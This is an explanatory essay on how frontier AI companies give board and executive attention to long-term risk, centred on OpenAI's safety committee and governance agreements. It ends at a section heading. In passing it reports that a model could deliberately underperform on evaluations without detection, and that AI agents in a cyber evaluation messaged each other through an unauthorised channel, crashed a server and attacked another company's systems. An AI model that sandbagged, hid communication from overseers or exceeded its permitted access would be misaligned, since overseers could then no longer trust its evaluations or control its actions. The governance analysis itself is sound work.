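# How Frontier AI Companies Allocate Leadership and Board Attention to Long-Term Risk

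## What leadership attention to long-term risk is and how outsiders can see it

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, which is now a division of SpaceX. These companies publish policies on the risk that their models might escape human control or help someone build a biological weapon, and the people in charge of those policies also have to launch products and answer to investors. Leadership attention to long-term risk means the time, information, authority and resources that executives and directors give to such dangers. Outsiders can rarely observe it directly because companies keep board minutes and internal briefings private, but they can see traces of it in charters, stock-market filings, published safety policies and, occasionally, delayed product launches.

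### One release and the people who could stop it

Attention to long-term risk matters most when a model is nearly ready, customers are waiting and the safety team wants more time to test. OpenAI faced this situation in the summer of 2026 with its Astra model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" abilities in cyberattack. OpenAI expanded its testing, paused internal work that fell short of stricter security requirements, and slowed development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, concluded that Astra did reach the critical level because, with the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and build attacks on many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The company also judged its new safeguards good enough.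 Two days later it released the model and described the protections in its *Safety overview* (2026).

Neither post says who decided to wait or who decided to stop waiting. Several people or groups could have made those decisions. Under OpenAI's published safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The board of directors can dismiss the chief executive. The Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors that belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, can halt a release. The foundation controls the company and appoints all its directors.

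Anthropic has a trust in the role that a foundation plays at OpenAI. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, five trustees elect a majority of the company's directors, and the company designed the arrangement to insulate them from any financial interest in Anthropic. It is less clear who makes the final decision about a dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

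In these arrangements, people further from the model have more formal power but know less about it. The engineers who run the tests cannot stop a launch by themselves, while the trustees and foundation directors, who can replace the people in charge, learn about the tests second-hand.

### Long-term risk and near-term safety

Long-term risk is severe harm from AI systems, mainly future, more capable ones, that does not show up in near-term business results. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) lists four domains where the company expects severe outcomes: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control, meaning people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

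Companies also do a great deal of safety work on harms that users already suffer, and the people who oversee it often oversee work on long-term risk too. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here," he said in a November 2025 interview for O'Brien's *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (2025). The concerns he listed included bioweapons, cyberattacks, the theft of model weights (the numerical values that determine how a model behaves) and the effects of chatbots on people's mental health. OpenAI was then facing a wrongful-death lawsuit from California parents whose teenage son had killed himself after lengthy conversations with ChatGPT.

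Outsiders who want to measure a board's attention to long-term risk have to separate it from attention to current harms, such as those to users' mental health. Assigning both to one committee has some merit, since a single release decision settles both. But bereaved parents, journalists and regulators will press directors about users' mental health whether or not the directors are interested, while nobody sues over an engineered pandemic that has not happened. A board could therefore spend many hours on "safety" in response to outside pressure and none on long-term risk.

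The word "oversight" is a poor guide to whether a board pays attention to long-term risk. In Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026), which the company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, the lead independent director, Robert Kimmitt, wrote that the board had overseen work on youth health and well-being, platform integrity and content governance. In a separate item on AI, he listed strategy, talent, frontier models and infrastructure. Both items concern the board's oversight, but neither is evidence that it considered catastrophic risk.

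Cybersecurity is hard to classify as either a long-term or a present risk. Before Astra's release, AI agents running one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, and OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks to harden its training infrastructure. Controlling AI agents had looked like a future problem, and the incident made it a present one. Once a risk has changed in this way, attention to it is weaker evidence of foresight, because any competently run business would respond.

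### What a board does, and how often

A board is the group of directors who oversee a company and can appoint and remove its chief executive, but do not run the business. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its shares went on sale to the public, describes the usual division of labour, in which the board oversees the most significant risks while management assesses them and puts controls in place. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) also separates decision-making from oversight. It argues that only the board both oversees senior managers' decisions and has the specific task of considering the longer term, and that without a board, managers can focus too much on short-term performance.

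Boards do this work part-time. Davis Polk's *Benchmarking Against the Spencer Stuart S&P 500 Board Practices Report* found that most boards in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, met six to nine times a year, with an average of eight, or one meeting every six or seven weeks. Korn Ferry's *Meeting Less, Talking More?* gives a range of two to nearly thirty meetings. OpenAI went from its first warning about Astra to the launch in 27 days, so a board on the average schedule might have met once in that time, or not at all.

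This is one reason boards hand standing tasks to committees. A board committee is a small group of directors with a particular job, such as audit or pay, and usually a written charter. Campos and colleagues note that US law has required listed companies to have an audit committee since 2002. Banks and insurers often have a risk committee as well. Committee members often have to be independent. According to Microsoft's *Board Committees*, only independent directors serve on that company's committees.

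A board committee concentrates time and expertise, but it does not necessarily add any power. Under Meta's *Charter of the Risk & Strategy Committee* (2025), the committee assists the board with oversight, and the board may take almost any action in the committee's place. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, belongs to the board of the foundation that controls the company selling the products.

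OpenAI's business and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that Anthropic's purpose is to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ..." That purpose gives directors a legal reason to accept a costly delay, but public benefit status does not specify how long a delay they should accept or how much money they should give up.

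### Four parts of attention

Leadership attention has four parts: time on the agenda, information received, power to act, and resources. Leaders can have some of these without the others. Directors may hold a veto but have no staff to advise them on when to use it, or they may receive thorough briefings on a decision that somebody else makes. Outsiders can sometimes find evidence of each part, though that evidence can be misleading.

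**Time** is usually measured by the number of meetings, which listed US companies disclose each year for the board and its main committees. This number can show that a safety committee with an impressive charter seldom meets, but it doesn't separate time spent on loss of control from time spent on executive pay or a data-centre contract. It also leaves out informal calls between directors, and Korn Ferry reports that boards are holding fewer official meetings. More meetings are not always better. One expert in the Korn Ferry article warned that directors with too many meetings may come to feel that missing one is "no big deal", while another thought two a year too few to judge a company's performance.

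**Information.** Some companies have rules on what management must report to directors. When OpenAI set up its safety committee in its present form, The Decoder reported that senior managers would brief the committee on the evaluations for major model releases. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, Kolter may also attend every meeting of the for-profit board as an observer. In September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation gave a similar observer's seat to Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined its board and the safety committee.

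These directors may not hear the bad news. Campos and colleagues describe how managers at each level have an incentive to report good results and leave out negative ones, so the people at the top receive only a small fraction of the information they need. They recommend having people whose job is to contradict: a chief risk officer who is not personally responsible for the risky decisions, and internal audit, a team inside the company that checks its controls and reports to the board's audit committee. A second source of information like this is better evidence that directors are informed than a required briefing, because management writes the briefing.

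Even an honest briefing to directors can be wrong if it relies on evaluation scores, because evaluations can miss problems. OpenAI disclosed at Astra's launch that, in adversarial tests where researchers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. The company also found Astra less likely than its predecessor to break safety restrictions.

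**Power.** Outsiders can look for a decision right, meaning written authority to approve, delay, stop or override. Companies have published a lot about how they make such decisions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve developers with safety policies. Evidence of how companies use these powers is much harder to find. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee can request delays until the company has met certain conditions, but he declined to say whether it had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

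If the committee had never used this power, the public record would not show why. The power might still be working, because management holds back weak releases that it expects the committee to object to, or the committee might be reluctant to confront management. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode, said in the same article that the commitments could matter a great deal or could "just be the words on paper", and that nobody yet knew which.

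A power can also fail when a board tries to use it. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. A company can also withdraw its own rules. Axios notes that in February 2026 Anthropic rolled back a commitment to pause training models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them.

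Budgets, staff, computing power and the delays a company accepts are the most concrete signs of leadership attention to long-term risk. But companies rarely publish a safety budget, and a single figure could combine content moderation with research on loss of control. OpenAI said that it monitors all of Astra's tool use by outside customers for misaligned behaviour at "significant compute cost", but did not give an amount. For directors with other jobs, staff may matter as much as money. Calvin was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire its own staff.

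A delay is the hardest of these signs to fake, since the company gives up revenue and lets competitors catch up. It deserves more weight than the existence of a committee, which requires almost no sacrifice. But even an announced delay can be hard to interpret, as the Astra delay shows. The 27 days are the time between two announcements. OpenAI had given no clear release date beforehand, as Axios pointed out, so outsiders can't work out how late the model was. The motive is also uncertain. OpenAI cited its safety policy, but it was also repairing its security after the Hugging Face incident, and the Trump administration was preparing a process for evaluating models before release. Any of these could have slowed the launch even if leaders had little concern for the long term. Outsiders also can't see delays that companies don't announce.

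### Who holds control

To read any of these signs, outsiders need to know whose attention to look for, which depends partly on share structure. Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, have dual-class shares (The Next Web, 2026). Some shares carry more votes than others, which lets founders keep control after selling much of the company. SpaceX has a stronger version of this structure. Microsoft has no controlling shareholder, and its closest equivalent to a safety committee is the committee that handles corporate social responsibility. Where the table lists a full board, that board has only the general oversight duty that every board has.

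| Company | Controlling body | Safety oversight body | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board | OpenAI Foundation |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust (majority of directors); founders (general shareholder votes) | Board, with the Trust as a separate check | Stokel-Walker; Campos and colleagues |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Alphabet's full board | The Next Web (share structure) |
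| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, through dual-class shares | Risk & Strategy Committee; Audit & Privacy Committee | Meta |
| Microsoft | No controlling shareholder | Environmental, Social, and Public Policy Committee | Microsoft |
| SpaceX's AI division (xAI) | Elon Musk, through high-vote shares | SpaceX's full board | SpaceX |

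## Why theory expects distant risks to lose out to commercial work

The people who control an AI company have limited time, and product launches, lawsuits and financing rounds compete for it. In the 1990s an organisation theorist and two economists proposed explanations of why some matters get more attention than others, and legal scholars have since used related ideas to explain what happens to companies with a mission. Much of this work is reasoning from assumptions, with little direct evidence from AI companies, but it yields fairly specific predictions about what a committee, a trust, a required review or a risk officer can change.

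### What reaches the agenda

William Ocasio's *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm* (1997) builds on Herbert Simon's observation, made fifty years earlier, that nobody can attend to everything that bears on a decision. Ocasio argued that explaining what a company does requires explaining how it distributes its decision-makers' attention. He defined attention as noticing, interpreting and spending time on both issues and the available responses, which he called "answers". By that definition, directors who have heard about loss of control but have never seen a workable proposal for preventing it are attending to the issue but not to an answer.

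Ocasio argues that leaders act on the few issues they are focusing on, and that their focus depends more on their situation than on their personal characteristics. In his view, the company's rules, resources and relationships largely determine that situation. To show that situations matter, he cited field experiments on littering by the psychologist Robert Cialdini and his collaborators. People littered less in clean places than in dirty ones, but they littered even less when they saw a single piece of litter in an otherwise clean place, because it drew their attention to the norm of not littering. Those experiments did not involve company decisions, but Ocasio also drew on Joseph Bower's 1970 study of investment decisions at a large American company, where managers at different stages of the process paid attention to different issues.

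Issues reach leaders through what Ocasio called channels, such as meetings, quarterly reports, budget requests and personnel evaluations. A committee that meets at a factory is likely to think more about manufacturing than one that meets at headquarters, and the length and agenda of the meeting affect which issues get any time. A company can also see its situation differently in different channels. Ocasio's example is a firm that considers long-term threats in its strategic plan but short-term cash flow when it decides what to invest in. An AI company could likewise treat loss of control as a grave danger in its safety policy but barely discuss it in the meeting where it sets a launch date.

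Boards have little time, as a hypothetical example shows. A board that holds six five-hour meetings a year meets for 30 hours. If every meeting includes a half-hour item on safety, safety gets 3 hours a year, or 10%. If the directors spend half of that on harms that users already suffer, long-term risk gets an hour and a half. If a financing discussion then overruns at two of the six meetings and the chair drops the safety item, long-term risk gets only one of the 30 hours.

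Commercial matters are less likely to lose attention. Sales, cash and competitors' launches produce new figures every month that someone is responsible for presenting, while an accident that has not happened produces none. Ocasio added that decision-makers favour the issues their company rewards them for resolving, and that limits on attention and resources bias a company towards building on what it already does.

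Ocasio's theory does not by itself predict that distant risks will lose out to commercial work. He wrote that a company might stand still, make the wrong change or adapt successfully, depending on sometimes small differences in its channels. He called the theory preliminary, and it is hard to refute because it can accommodate all three outcomes. Joseph (2024) notes in *Research Frontiers on the Attention-Based View of the Firm* that the theory has nevertheless become influential in strategy research. Its most useful prediction for AI companies is that the same leaders will behave differently if someone changes the meetings they attend and the reports they receive.

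### Rewards for work that can be measured

Leaders may see a problem clearly and still have good personal reasons to work on something else. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, opened with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters of the idea expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests did not measure. (In 1989 a South Carolina teacher had gone further and passed test answers to her pupils to improve her performance rating.)

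In the model, an employer wants several things from a worker, who chooses how much effort to put into each. The employer sees imperfect measures of the results and pays a fixed wage plus a commission on what it can measure. In the version most relevant here, how hard the worker finds the job depends only on total effort, so putting more effort into one task makes effort on the others harder. The worker will divide effort between two tasks only if a little extra effort earns the same on either. If nobody can measure the second task, it earns no commission, so the employer can keep the worker on it only by paying no commission on the first. Holmstrom and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage alone can be the best contract even when part of the output is easy to measure. Their conclusion depends on the assumption that people willingly do some work without extra reward.

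At an AI company, the board is roughly in the position of an employer and the chief executive in that of a worker. Revenue is easy to count, but there is no agreed measure of progress against loss of control, and for years it may be impossible to tell good precautions from good luck.

A simpler example, which is not from their paper, shows how strong the effect can be. A leader has 10 hours to split between revenue work, *r*, and safety work, *s*, and wants to maximise

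b√r + √s, where r + s = 10.

The square roots mean that each extra hour on a task brings less than the hour before. The number *b* is what the leader gains from revenue work relative to safety work. At the best split, a little more time on either task brings the same gain:

b / (2√r) = 1 / (2√s), so √r = b√s, and r/s = b².

If b = 1, the leader spends 5 hours each on revenue work and safety. If b = 3, the leader spends 9 hours on revenue work and 1 on safety, so tripling the relative reward for revenue work multiplies the ratio of hours by nine. The leader values safety equally in both cases, because the term √s is the same. Appointing people who sincerely worry about long-term risk may therefore not be enough.

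All this depends on the two kinds of work competing for effort. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best commission on the measured task, when the other is unmeasurable, has the numerator

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₂₂ describes how quickly effort on the unmeasured task gets harder for the worker as they do more of it. C₁₂ is positive if effort on one task makes the other harder, and negative if it makes the other easier. When C₁₂ is negative, rewarding revenue also produces safety. This is probably the case for some safety work. For example, getting a model to follow instructions reliably makes it easier to sell as well as easier to control. It is not the case for an extra month spent checking whether a finished model could help someone build a biological weapon. The theory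 therefore predicts that companies will neglect mainly the safety work that no customer pays for.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers paying company leaders for safety through grants of shares that would grow or shrink over three years depending on whether the company met safety goals. Whoever measured safety would have great influence over everyone's pay, and the chapter cites research finding that executives nearly always meet the environmental and social targets in their pay plans. Three years is also a short time if the danger is decades away, but staff would be unlikely to accept pay that arrived much later. The objection about timing has weakened since early 2025, now that Astra has reached OpenAI's critical level for cyberattack, but the measurement problem remains.

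### How a mission drifts

OpenAI and Anthropic were meant to differ from ordinary companies because their founders wrote a public mission into their structure. In 2017 the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales explained why such missions tend to erode, a process they called amoral drift. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts their argument, in which a bidder offers a high price for a company because it plans to raise profits by doing something harmful. A shareholder who dislikes the harm weighs it against the price, but only in proportion to the chance that her own decision changes the outcome. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she would give up $1,000 to prevent the harm, has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding the outcome, and would earn $50 from the sale. The harm then counts for 10 cents, so she sells. If enough shareholders reason this way, the bidder wins even though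 most of them would have preferred the company as it was. Directors who want to stay in control anticipate this and adopt the profitable, harmful strategy themselves. They may do so even without a bidder, because they believe they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School first applied this idea to AI companies in *AI Is Testing the Limits of Corporate Governance* (2023), after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter develops it further, arguing that OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders but left them exposed to employees and suppliers with more leverage. Start-ups have little cash and banks are reluctant to lend to them, so they pay scarce engineers, and sometimes suppliers of computing power, with a share of future profits. Employees paid only a salary would tend to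 prefer a stable company, but those with shares have a reason to favour risk because they gain so much if it pays off. In early 2024, OpenAI's staff could sell shares at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. Unlike ordinary shareholders, these employees can also walk out, and a cloud supplier can cut off the servers.

Investors and competitors add to the pressure. Venture capital funds depend on a few enormous successes, so they have reason to encourage high-risk strategies. If one company becomes cautious, engineers and investors who doubt the warnings about AI can take their skills and money to a rival. In the worked example, each of these groups raises *b*.

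The evidence for this account is thin. It comes largely from OpenAI, and the chapter acknowledges that it can only speculate about what happened there. The account also assumes that financial interest outweighs the concern for safety that brought some employees to these companies. Still, it is more plausible than an explanation based on hypocrisy, because it does not require anyone to abandon the mission deliberately.

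Stock-market listings change the argument somewhat, because the chapter described private companies, which don't have many small shareholders who could sell to a bidder. SpaceX has since listed its shares and Anthropic has filed to do so, which brings back Hart and Zingales's original worry. A bidder could not win control of Anthropic just by buying ordinary shares, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors. But a supermajority of investors can terminate the trust (Fortune, 2026). In November 2026, Tallarita discussed Anthropic's filing with Kevin Frazier (2026) in *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, including what could make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts starkly with profit.

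Anthropic's founders have an answer to the theory of drift, which is that the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. Its outside lawyers described this belief in an article for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. The argument has some merit, because safety research on the most capable models requires access to them, they are expensive to build, and a company with no customers has little influence on how others behave. Less executive time on safety can also mean more money for it, since a chief executive who spends nine hours in ten on revenue may finance a far larger safety team than one who spends five. But a company could use the same argument to justify almost any step towards profit. OpenAI, for instance, defended its move to a for-profit structure by saying that donations and capped returns could not cover the cost of its mission.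 The argument is much more convincing if a company says in advance what share of its revenue will go to safety, or at what point it would give up a sale.

Tallarita doubts that company structures can control catastrophic AI risk for long. In passages reproduced in Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023), he accepts that good governance can help during a transitional phase but calls on governments to take over. He argues that once an AI system has become uncontrollable, it is too late for a safety-minded board to shut it down.

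### What each remedy should change

Holmstrom and Milgrom found that an employer who cannot measure an important task should rely less on rewards and more on rules about how workers spend their time. The structures AI companies have built around their boards are largely rules of this kind, and each should affect a different part of the problem.

A board committee reserves time for safety. In the worked example, suppose a rule requires the leader with b = 3 to spend at least 3 hours on safety. The leader then spends 7 hours on revenue and 3 on safety. This triples the time for safety and lowers the leader's total by only roughly 3%, from 10 to about 9.67. But the leader still gains from every minute moved back to revenue, so someone else has to enforce the rule.

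A committee can also let the rest of the board stop thinking about the subject. Ocasio observed that specialised positions allow people to concentrate on certain problems and ignore others, and directors outside the committee may assume the matter is taken care of. Suppose the invented board has nine directors. Four of them form a safety committee that meets four times a year for two hours, and the full board's half-hour safety item shrinks to a ten-minute report. Each committee member now spends 9 hours a year on safety, up from 3, while each of the other five spends 1. The board's total rises from 27 director-hours a year to 41, but most of its members know less about the subject than before. This would matter less at OpenAI, where the committee can halt a release itself, than at Meta, where the committee only assists the full board.

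A chief executive can also influence a committee without being a member. Ocasio gives the example of a board's pay committee, where the chief executive is not in the room but still shapes what the members attend to through his or her influence over the board.

A trust or a controlling foundation changes who picks the directors. Hart and Zingales suggested modelling boards on those of charitable foundations as one defence against drift. Directors whom investors cannot remove have less to lose by approving a costly delay, which lowers *b* for the board. *b* stays the same for the chief executive, staff with shares and a cloud supplier. A trust should therefore help most when the board chooses a chief executive or weighs a delay that investors dislike, and least when employees threaten to leave.

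Legal scholars disagree about whether the people who pick the directors will use their power too little or use it badly. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* leans towards the first view. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which gives them little time to develop the sense of ownership that seems to help foundation-owned companies do well. Some shareholders can sue to enforce the trust, but they are unlikely to sue trustees for allowing something dangerous and profitable. In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard worry that such people will use their power badly. They found only one earlier case in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors, at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's when Unilever owned it. According to the abstract, which LexBlog published, those guardians harmed investors and achieved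 the opposite of their mission. A single case is weak evidence, but it suggests that independence from investors does not guarantee good judgement.

Required reviews help information reach the board. Without one, directors learn of a worrying test result only if a manager decides to raise it. Campos and colleagues propose "if-then" rules, under which a company must show that its safeguards meet a set standard once a model passes a matching threshold on a measure of danger. If such a rule also requires a report to the board, the test result triggers the discussion, and nobody has to volunteer bad news while colleagues are focused on a launch.

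Outside directors still depend on management for the facts, so a review determines when they hear about a danger but does not ensure that they hear all of it. Anthropic's trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, subject to exceptions such as customer confidentiality, but they cannot ask for a result they do not know exists. The multitask model also suggests that, because a review makes part of safety measurable, people who want to pass it may focus on the tested dangers and neglect the untested ones, much as critics of test-based pay expected teachers to do.

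An independent risk officer can argue for attention to long-term risk without their own success depending on a product launch. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of how an employer should divide many small tasks between two identical workers supports creating such a post. In the model, the employer should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other the tasks that are hardest to measure, with no task shared. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly for results without drawing effort away from the second worker's tasks. For an AI company, this implies paying the risk officer a fixed salary, without a large holding of shares that would rise in value with a successful release.

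The same result implies that once one person is responsible for safety, the employer has reason to strengthen everyone else's commercial rewards, so the chief executive may end up caring more about revenue than before. Some tasks also cannot be divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom noted that a worker paid by the piece may always be able to trade care for speed. A launch date involves the same trade, because one decision determines both how much revenue the company gains and how much testing it does. A risk officer can argue for waiting, but someone still has to choose the date. If the officer reports only to the chief executive, the chief executive will be better informed, but *b* will still be 3.

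## What OpenAI's governing documents require of its directors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sat on its Safety and Security Committee for the first four months, even though the committee oversaw his launches. *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI's new safety board* (Morris, 2024) reports that Altman announced in 2024 that he would lead the new committee, weeks after he had dismantled its predecessor. Two prominent members of the earlier group, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company, and Leike accused it of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". The new committee could only make recommendations. When Zico Kolter joined in August, OpenAI (2024) listed six directors on the committee, including Altman, along with some of the company's technical experts.

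In September 2024 Altman left the committee and Kolter became its chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. The committee gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until the company had dealt with the committee's concerns. The directors set out the committee's powers in a written resolution dated September 15, 2024, which OpenAI has not published.

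A board can normally take back a power it gives a committee, but the restructuring of October 2025 made that harder. OpenAI had planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated for months and agreed not to object, but only after the nonprofit kept control. Kolter told O'Brien that the agreements largely confirmed authority his committee already had. However, the foundation must now notify California before any material change to that authority, and neither side can end the California agreement alone.

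### The agreements clause by clause

Most of the detail is in OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025). Delaware's conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), are much the same.

The foundation can appoint and remove directors of OpenAI Group PBC, the company that sells the products, because it holds a special class of shares, which the foundation's board may choose to give up. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or, in most cases, create new shares with a vote on directors.

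Other shareholders can remove directors too. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition of advocates critical of the restructuring, cites a provision in the company's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders dismiss up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. The foundation held 26% of the shares at the restructuring. If each share carries one vote, the other shareholders would need about 90% of their own votes to remove a director the foundation wanted to keep (66.7 ÷ 74). If new share issues cut the foundation's holding to 15%, they would need about 78%.

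Directors of a public benefit corporation normally have to balance several interests, but the most unusual clause in OpenAI's documents suspends this requirement for safety and security issues. On those issues, OpenAI's company directors must consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". In the earlier worked example, directors following this clause would ignore *b*, the extra reward for revenue work.

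That is a strong rule, but it applies only once somebody has classed a matter as one of safety or security, and OpenAI has not said publicly how it decides which matters qualify. The rule clearly covers a decision to stop a dangerous release. It is much less clear whether it covers a decision to give a safety team less computing power, or to promise customers a launch date before testing has begun. The coalition regretted that the rule does not explicitly extend to lobbying. The rule also does not require directors to discuss any particular risk, so they can comply with it without spending any time on loss of control.

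The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when a model meets the company's thresholds for release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ordinarily leaves the release decision to the chief executive, so the committee can overrule him even when he has followed the framework. Robert Bartlett of Stanford Law School told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

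The wording covers releases, though, and some of the worst dangers may come before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 ran on models still in testing. The committee does oversee "model development and deployment", and a contract between the foundation and the company gives it "an effective approval right" over company actions relating to safety and security. That might be enough to stop a training run, but outsiders can't tell because OpenAI must show the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it.

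Kolter has the right to observe the company's board and its committees. He also receives everything that management regularly sends the company's directors, and anything else it sends them about safety and security. The chair of the safety committee may not be a company director.

Several clauses require OpenAI to report to the attorneys general or the public:

- Senior company executives must be available to meet California's attorney general every quarter.
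- Members of the foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. The memorandum contains no equivalent duty for the Safety and Security Committee.
- The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors. The attorney general may hire experts to review such a deal at the foundation's expense.

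These channels have not made it easy for the state to get information. California later sued both the foundation and the company over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It also alleges that the company answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these claims yet, but if they are true, regular meetings gave the state's lawyers less information than they needed.

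### The committee has asked for delays

Kolter had declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever held up a model. Six months later, he answered under oath as a witness in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman. According to the transcript quoted in Not For Private Gain (2026), the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, its requests for more information or data before the final review delayed a model. He also testified that nobody had pushed back.

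This is the best public evidence that the committee does more than listen to briefings. Requests for data may matter as much as formal delays, because they show that members wanted more than management had given them. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what worried the committee. The delays could have been about a chatbot's effect on teenagers rather than long-term risk.

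There is also no public case of the committee forbidding a release that management still wanted to make. This might mean that management accepts the committee's authority, or that the committee has so far asked only for things that were easy to grant. A committee order to delay a major product for a long time just before a financing round would be a much better test of that authority.

### Where the documents are silent

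The memorandum is far more specific about the committee's power than about the other parts of attention.

| Part of attention | What the memorandum provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Nothing for the committee | How often it meets, for how long, and how early it sees a new model |
| Information | The chair may observe company board meetings and receives what company directors receive | What managers must tell the committee about incidents, and whether employees can approach it directly |
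| Power | An approval right on safety and security; the power to halt releases | What counts as safety and security, and whether the committee can stop training or internal use |
| Resources | Free access to company staff, research and models that the foundation reasonably needs for its mission | The committee's own staff, budget and outside advisers |

The agreement sets no minimum number of safety meetings and does not require that the committee see test results some days before a launch. Such rules would have been easy to add, since the same document sets a timetable for executives' meetings with the attorney general and requires yearly training for directors who sit on both boards. The unpublished contract or resolution may contain them.

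The gap in resources should be the easiest to close. The foundation's board settles any disagreement with the company about what support the foundation reasonably needs, and the company has to provide that support free of charge. Yet in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although it had hired people to give grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the Musk trial that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". He was answering a question about safety researchers, so his testimony does not prove that the committee lacks help. But "grantmaking organization" is an odd description of a foundation that can veto the company's safety decisions.

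The OpenAI Foundation could afford to hire specialists to read test results for its part-time directors. It planned to spend at least $1 billion in a year, and twenty specialists at a hypothetical $1 million each would cost 2% of that. With their help, directors could ask much better questions than if they depended on management's summary.

Getting information is a harder problem, as the weeks before the Hugging Face attack show. Not For Private Gain's account of those weeks draws largely on OpenAI's own disclosures. From May 12, the day Kolter testified, OpenAI's agents were exchanging messages through an unauthorised channel. On June 27 staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and OpenAI patched it and resumed cyber evaluations three days later. After the attack, the company took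 a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. Kolter's right to information would not have helped if management had told the company's directors nothing. The published agreements contain no duty to report incidents, and even such a duty might have failed if managers did not understand what they were seeing. OpenAI has since said the committee would oversee its investigation.

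Employees can be another source of bad news. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the committee and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that OpenAI had made their former colleagues on safety work afraid to speak by dismissing them. They wrote to the committee because they saw it as responsible for oversight. The memorandum does not give staff a protected way to contact the committee.

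### Nine directors with two jobs

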